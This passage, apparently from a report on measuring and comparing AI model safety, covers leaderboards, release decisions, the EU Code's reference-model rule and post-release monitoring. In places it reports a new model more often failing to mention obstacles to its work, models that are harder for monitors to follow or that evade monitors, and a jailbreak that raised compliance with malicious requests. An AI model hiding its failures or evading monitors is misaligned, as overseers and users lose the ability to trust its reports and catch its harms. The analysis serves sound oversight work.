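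Researchers who train models for new domains, such as another hospital or another style of picture, have faced a similar problem. By 2020 they had published more than thirty training methods. Each method can produce many versions of a model, and some papers did not explain how the researchers chose among them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method is incomplete without a selection rule, because every rule depends on an assumption about how the new domain relates to the old ones. They trained 45,900 networks to compare three rules. The last column of the table gives the average accuracy of standard training in the new domain.

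| Choose the version with the best results on | Assumption | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases from the known domains | The new domain resembles the known ones | 67.0% |
| Known domains left out of training one at a time | All the domains come from one larger population | 63.8% |
| Labeled cases from the new domain | Such cases are available | 68.9% |

No training method did much better than standard training, so the selection rule could matter more than the method. Much of the difference between selection rules comes from one dataset of colored digits, in which the relation between image and label changes between domains. Without that dataset, the three averages are 69.5%, 68.7% and 70.7%.

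On the colored digits, the selection rule also determined which method looked better. When the researchers chose versions using data from the new domain, invariant risk minimization beat standard training, 70.2% to 58.5%. When they chose using held-out cases from the known domains, it trailed, 51.8% to 52.0%. Researchers who choose with data from the new domain can therefore report an advantage that users without such data won't get.

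For a hospital choosing a model, the second rule means relying on results from other hospitals. This is reasonable if the hospital is much like one picked at random from the same group as the others, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that nobody can test this assumption in advance.

If only the mix of cases changes and the buyer knows the new mix, the buyer can reweight the test cases to match it. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes this reweighting as a correction for the bias in ordinary validation. In the example of easy and hard items, moving from 80% easy items to 50% means counting each easy item 0.625 times and each hard item 2.5 times.

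The test data may be incomplete because of earlier decisions, as when a hospital has results only for the patients doctors chose to test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) corrects for both the missing data and a changed population. On intensive-care records, this estimated a model's error more accurately than correcting for only one.

A buyer with a few labeled cases from the new population may not need to pick a single model. *Learning the Pareto Frontier of Predictive Models under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses such cases to combine several candidates, on the grounds that none is best under every shift.

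### Ranking agents by predictive validity

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose ranking AI agents by predictive validity instead of average score. They define predictive validity as the correlation between agents' ranks on a test and their ranks in new conditions. Because this correlation describes a whole leaderboard, they also propose a score for each agent:

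score = α × average result − β × variation in rank across new conditions − γ × spread of results across scenarios

The new conditions would be unused scenarios, a type of equipment left out of the original ranking, and requests with different wording or irrelevant details. The researchers have not yet set the three weights. One weakness of the score is that it penalizes a rise in rank as much as a fall. In the three-model example, A ranks first, third and first, while B ranks third, first and third, so both get the same penalty for variation in rank. C gets none because it always comes second.

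The main evidence comes from a competition to build agents for industrial maintenance, for which 149 teams registered. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) compares scores on public and hidden scenarios. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.69 for 20 entries in the planning track, but −0.13 for 13 entries in the execution track. The public leader in execution fell from 72.7% on the public scenarios to 45.5% on the hidden ones, while two other teams rose from 45.5% to 63.6%.

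However, each set had only 11 scenarios, so the leader's fall amounts to succeeding on 5 instead of 8. Chance alone gives a score based on 11 scenarios a standard error of about 15 points. If the teams' true scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, two such tests under identical conditions would have a correlation of only about 0.3. The 95% interval for the execution result runs from −0.64 to +0.45, so the data can't establish whether the hidden scenarios changed the order. The overall winner was also uncertain because it came first in only 44% of 80 alternative ways of combining the scores.

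Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues specify results that would refute their position. For example, the correlation between old and new ranks must be below 0.85 for at least two of the three kinds of new conditions. Short tests could easily meet that requirement by chance. The researchers acknowledge that they have not run the trial and have no data linking their rankings to results in deployed systems.

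### What to measure next

Before paying for more tests, the company can check whether the results could change its choice. Khosravi and Huo propose assuming that the current choice is as bad, and the alternatives as good, as the evidence allows, then choosing again. If the choice stays the same, the company needs no more tests. Model A leads model C by 2.0 on the weighted average, so it remains the choice if no rate is off by more than 1 per 1,000. If the choice changes, only tests that compare the old choice with the new one are worth paying for.

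More tests of the same kind will not correct a biased score. Khosravi and Huo compared clicks with likes in a log of video recommendations and found that the error from relying on clicks typically varied by about 13 percentage points between the options. When they allowed for errors that large on a language-model benchmark, they could identify the best assignment of models in only 1 of 210 cases. A company that relies on a judge model should therefore have people check a sample of its verdicts before buying thousands more.

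If the scoring is sound, the next test should cover the condition that adds most to the uncertainty about which model to choose. A condition adds more when the gap between the leading candidates is less certain and when the stakes (the condition's share of usage multiplied by the severity of its harms) are higher. The table compares A and C after 1,000 requests per model in each condition. The last two columns show the standard error multiplied by the stakes.

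| Condition | Lower rate | Standard error of the gap | All harms equally serious | Harms under pressure 10 times as serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | A, by 3 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Sustained pressure | C, by 6 | 7.2 | 0.7 | 7.2 |
| Agent work | A, by 2 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The order of A and C is least certain in agent work, but agent work is too small a part of the company's usage to affect the choice much. If all harms are equally serious, the company should run more tests on ordinary requests. If harms under pressure are ten times as serious, C leads A by 3.4 on the weighted average, with a standard error of 7.6, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the results under pressure. In that case, the company should next test A and C under pressure, and include B if the budget allows, since B is only 1.8 behind C.

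## What laboratories, buyers and regulators do with safety comparisons

Laboratories compare models on safety to decide whether to release a new version, buyers to decide which product to adopt, and regulators to decide how much scrutiny a model needs. A reversal in the rankings harms each of them in a different way.

A laboratory that releases a less safe version of a model puts all its customers at risk at once. If it hosts the model, it can restore the old version, but it can't recall an open model that people have already downloaded. A buyer who picks the wrong product puts only their own service at risk, though switching later may mean rewriting prompts and retraining staff.

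A regulator who exempts a model from testing because it looks no more dangerous than an older one risks a large harm to save a much smaller sum. Suppose outside tests cost €1 million and would prevent €1 billion of harm if the model is dangerous. Skipping them saves money on average only if the chance that the model is dangerous is below one in 1,000. A comparison that is right 95% of the time would be accurate enough for many buyers, but not nearly accurate enough to justify skipping the tests.

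### Is the new version as safe as the old one?

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compared two new models with GPT-6 Astra, released ten weeks earlier. The new models scored about the same on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work.

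A new version of a model can fail less often than the old one and still leave more failures unreported. Suppose the old version fails at 10% of tasks and reports 90% of those failures, while the new one fails at 6% and reports 60%. Unreported failures rise from 1% to 2.4% of tasks. The new version is better for a company that checks every result but worse for one that relies on the model to report its failures. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce unreported failures, but customers who run the model in other software don't automatically get those instructions.

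The table compares this release with the previous one, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes. The last column also uses the highlights of the GPT-6.2 system card that Mowshowitz reproduces.

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra against GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | Better | Worse at first; OpenAI then adjusted what the model refuses |
| Improper actions in workplace tasks | Fewer | Fewer |
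| Mentioning obstacles | – | Worse in two tests |
| How well monitors can follow its reasoning | Worse | Worse in some tests |

Neither release qualifies as "at least as safe as the last model" if that means no worse on any measure. The first release qualifies if it means better on most measures, but this reading treats all measures as equally important. Laboratories use monitors to count other kinds of misbehavior, so when a model is harder to monitor, some of its apparent improvement on other measures could come from missed cases.

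OpenAI did report one improvement without a trade-off. GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely and was also less likely to refuse harmless ones, although these goals usually conflict.

A rule that no test score may fall would also stop good releases. If a laboratory runs 20 independent tests on two equally safe versions, and each test has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant decline by luck, at least one will show such a decline 40% of the time. A laboratory can avoid this by deciding in advance which declines would block a release and retesting those with new items.

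A new version that scores "about the same" as the old one may also be worse by more than the test can detect. Suppose the two versions have equal scores on a 200-item test but get different results on 15% of the items. The standard error of the gap is 2.7 points, so the new version could still be about 4.5 points worse. Ruling out a decline of more than 2 points takes about 1,000 items.

Small declines can also add up when a laboratory compares each version only with the one before. Five releases, each 2 points worse than the last, would leave a model 10 points worse than the one customers first approved, and a 200-item test could easily miss each 2-point decline. Also comparing each release with a fixed older version would reveal the accumulated decline.

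Mowshowitz also objects to equal scores because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenges to become harder as models improve, so he takes similar scores to mean that OpenAI is losing ground. He has a point about the stakes, at least, because the same rate of misbehavior can do more damage in a more capable model, and GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released publicly that meets its "High" threshold for helping to improve AI itself.

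OpenAI doesn't present these tests as sufficient. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, it added a note to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI describes static tests as a way to measure known risks and pairs them with monitoring and adversarial audits, in which testers actively look for bad behavior.

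### What leaderboards reward

A laboratory comparing versions of its own model has a reason to want the right answer, but on a public leaderboard it also has a reason to want a high rank. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a 2026 ICML paper, models this as a game in which the leaderboard's designer chooses how to test, and then several developers decide at the same time how much to spend on raising their scores. In the game, each model has a true quality that nobody observes, and the spending raises its benchmark score without changing that quality.

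The paper proves that current benchmarks create games with no Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices that no player would want to change after seeing the others'. In an invented example, model A has a true quality of 70 and model B has 68. First place is worth 10 to either developer, each extra point costs 1, and A wins ties. If neither developer spends anything, B's can take first place for slightly more than 2. A's developer can then spend a little to regain it, and the bidding continues until A's developer has spent 8 and reached 78. B's developer would now have to spend more than 10 to win, so it gives up. A's developer then no longer needs to spend 8, but if it stops, B's developer has a reason to start again, so no pair of fixed budgets is stable.

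The remedy studied in the paper is to give every submitted model the same practice on the benchmark before ranking it, as Zhang and colleagues did in the train-before-test study. A developer gains little from practice that every model will get anyway. In the invented example, suppose the shared practice reduces each point a developer buys to a tenth of a point. B's developer would have to spend 20 to win a prize worth 10, so neither developer spends and the better model comes first. The paper proves that, under what it calls mild conditions, its game has exactly one equilibrium, which ranks the models by true quality. In the example, the remedy fails if the gap in quality is less than 1 point, because closing it would cost B's developer less than the prize is worth.

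The theorem is less useful for safety than for ability. It assumes that each model has one true quality, but strictness and truthfulness are nearly unrelated across models. Giving every model the same safety training before the test would also hide how the models behave as sold, which is what most buyers need to know.

Developers can also raise a model's rank on a vote-based leaderboard by entering more models. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) simulated this by adding ten copies of whichever model would help a given model most. The usual gain was one to seven places, but one model rose from 19th to fourth. Ranks can also shift without any intent to manipulate, since including or removing another developer's family of models moved some models by up to four places. A buyer who sees a model rise three places should therefore check whether the model itself changed or only the set of models it was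 ranked against.

One proposed defense is to have developers rank their own models and then correct the scores to match. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) explains how this can give developers a reason to lie. Suppose a developer knows that its closed model is better than its open one. If the closed model has bad luck in the votes, the correction lowers the open model's score to the same level. A developer that has no chance of winning the overall ranking but might win the one for open models may therefore falsely rank its open model higher. The paper proposes ignoring the developer's ranking once there are enough votes to order the models with confidence.

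The choice of score affects what models developers build as well as how those models rank. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) cites work by Donahue and Raghavan in which ranking by ordinary win rate can push developers toward similar models, while some weighted win rates can encourage them to specialize. A leaderboard that pushes developers toward similar models harms buyers with unusual needs, even if its ranking is accurate.

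### What a buyer's leaderboard leaves out

Artificial Analysis says it wants its Safety Index to help people choose the models that best suit their uses. It launched the index in December 2026, along with a list of risks to businesses. It developed the list with Microsoft, NVIDIA and other companies. The list has five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias. So far the index covers parts of only two, cybersecurity and content.

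A bank may worry that a chatbot will reveal customers' details, and a clinic may worry that it will agree with whatever patients say. The index lists both risks but does not yet rank models on them. These buyers can use it to rule out models with serious weaknesses in other areas, but they would still have to test the remaining models on their own requests, with the filters and tools they plan to use.

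### The EU rule on "similarly safe or safer" models

The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) allows a provider to use a comparison with an older model to reduce the scrutiny of a new one. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, which is binding law. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers (The Next Web, August 2026). The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Its chairs assumed that the rules would cover about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

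Providers that sign the Code normally assess each major risk from a new model fully. The four risks that every signatory must consider are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the provider tests the model and applies criteria it set beforehand, with a safety margin, to decide whether the danger is acceptable.

The provider can do less if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To serve as a reference for a particular risk, a model must meet three requirements:

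- It was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has passed a full assessment and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The provider knows enough about how it works, which the Code assumes for the provider's own models.
- There is no other good reason to think its risk is unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions:

- **Scenarios:** The provider foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
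- **Scores:** On light-weight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, all of its scores are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- **Differences:** The provider knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

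A provider whose model qualifies doesn't have to arrange independent tests for that risk or give outside evaluators free access after release. It generally doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report either. It still has to run the benchmarks to the Code's standard of rigor and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

The rule avoids some of the problems with safety rankings. It treats each risk separately, so a model can qualify on manipulation and still need full testing on cyberattacks. A provider also can't call a model acceptable just because it beats a bad competitor, since most reference models must have passed their own assessment. A model that skipped parts of the assessment doesn't seem to qualify as a reference for the next model, which would prevent drift from building up over a series of releases.

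Each condition could still miss a reversal. The condition on scenarios depends on which scenarios the provider thinks of. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a company that trains three sizes of the same model, shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to a smaller one. But companies may use the smaller model in far more products because it is cheap. If each request is half as likely to cause harm but the model gets ten times as many requests, it causes five times as much harm. The Code lists the number of users as a source of risk, so a careful provider would consider this.

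Even a new model that is only as able as its reference would rarely meet the condition on scores. With ten independent benchmarks, the chance that it scores no higher than the reference on any of them is about 1 in 1,000. A provider that disregards increases of up to two standard errors would accept the model 79% of the time. With 200 items per benchmark, and models whose results differ on 15% of them, that provider would miss a true increase of 11 points on one benchmark only about 2% of the time, but would miss a 3-point increase about two-thirds of the time. The Code addresses this by requiring a safety margin wide enough to account for measurement error, but it doesn't specify how wide.

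The condition on scores tests whether a model is less capable, which is a poor guide to how well it resists misuse. A less capable model with weaker safeguards could meet that condition, so the outcome would depend on whether it also met the condition on differences.

That condition covers only differences that the provider knows about, and outside tests are one way to discover them. For example, SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra without OpenAI's filters and found that it refused dangerous biological requests far less often than GPT-6 Astra had. Mowshowitz reports that the new model did slightly worse on OpenAI's main tests of biological ability, so comparing those scores alone would have suggested no added risk. GPT-6.2 Astra probably would not have qualified under the EU rule, because its general ability had risen and it did slightly better on the hardest biology tests,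 but a smaller model with the same fault might have.

Under the Code's glossary, such comparisons concern a single version of each model, so a result for a version with filters doesn't automatically cover the same model without them. If a reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment that the provider skipped. That is a long time given how quickly models can be replaced, as OpenAI's leading model was after ten weeks.

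The Code also exempts a provider from protecting a model against theft if the model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain nothing. But the exemption itself doesn't specify which abilities to compare, and a model that is weaker overall can still be better at, say, designing proteins.

### Official comparisons and audits in the United States

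The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compares Chinese models with American ones. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) reports that the most secure DeepSeek model tested complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. The gap would be about 20 standard errors even if each figure had come from only 75 requests. This is strong evidence that the DeepSeek models were easier to misuse with that jailbreak. It doesn't establish how the American models rank against each other, or how a DeepSeek model would perform with a buyer's own filters in place.

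The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Buyers usually care about the second, which is harder to estimate and still covers only questions like those in the benchmark.

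The main American commitment on outside audits doesn't appear to rely on comparing models. Under the White House accord of September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The announced terms concern how companies manage risk, so an auditor could approve all six companies or none, regardless of how their models rank.

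### Rankings, minimum standards and monitoring

A minimum standard can be applied without deciding which model is best. Every model can fail it, whereas a ranking always puts some model first. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for safeguards alongside its leaderboard. Its estimates of what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak show how such a standard could work. If the minimum were $10,000, for example, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would fail, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would pass.

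But a change in test conditions can affect whether a model meets a minimum standard even if the ranking stays the same. In Zhang's experiment with judge instructions, DeepSeek V3 came last under every wording, but a regulator with a limit of 20% harmful answers would have approved it under some wordings and rejected it under others. A standard therefore has to specify the judge, the attacks and the safeguards in use, and someone has to update it as attackers improve.

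Static comparison is better suited to finding large differences cheaply. Anyone can repeat a public test and check the result, which isn't true of a company's private trial. A public test can also be short, like the 75-prompt test that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues designed. A small charity that can't afford its own tests benefits from avoiding a model that complies with most malicious requests, even if the ranking can't identify the best of the rest. A public ranking also gives developers a reason to fix weaknesses, if the easiest way to rise is to make the model safer.

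Tests in the buyer's own setting are the most relevant to the buyer's decision. But they are expensive, and a few hundred requests will usually miss rare harms. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 requests, a tester needs about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and a popular service may handle that many in an hour.

Monitoring after release can catch harms that no practical test would. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began monitoring all outside use in which the model operates tools, and it says this takes significant computing power. The EU Code also requires monitoring after release, and lists user feedback, incident reports and public leaderboards as possible methods. But monitoring reveals a harm only after it has occurred, and a model that is good at evading monitors will look safer than it is.

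Monitoring only the chosen model also can't reveal a reversal, because it doesn't show how the rejected model would have behaved. A buyer could send a small, random share of suitable requests to the runner-up. With 5% of 200,000 monthly requests, the runner-up would handle 10,000 a month, enough to detect a difference between harm rates of 1% and 2% but not between one in 10,000 and two in 10,000. For the rarest and most serious harms, deliberate attacks by skilled testers remain the more practical way to compare models.
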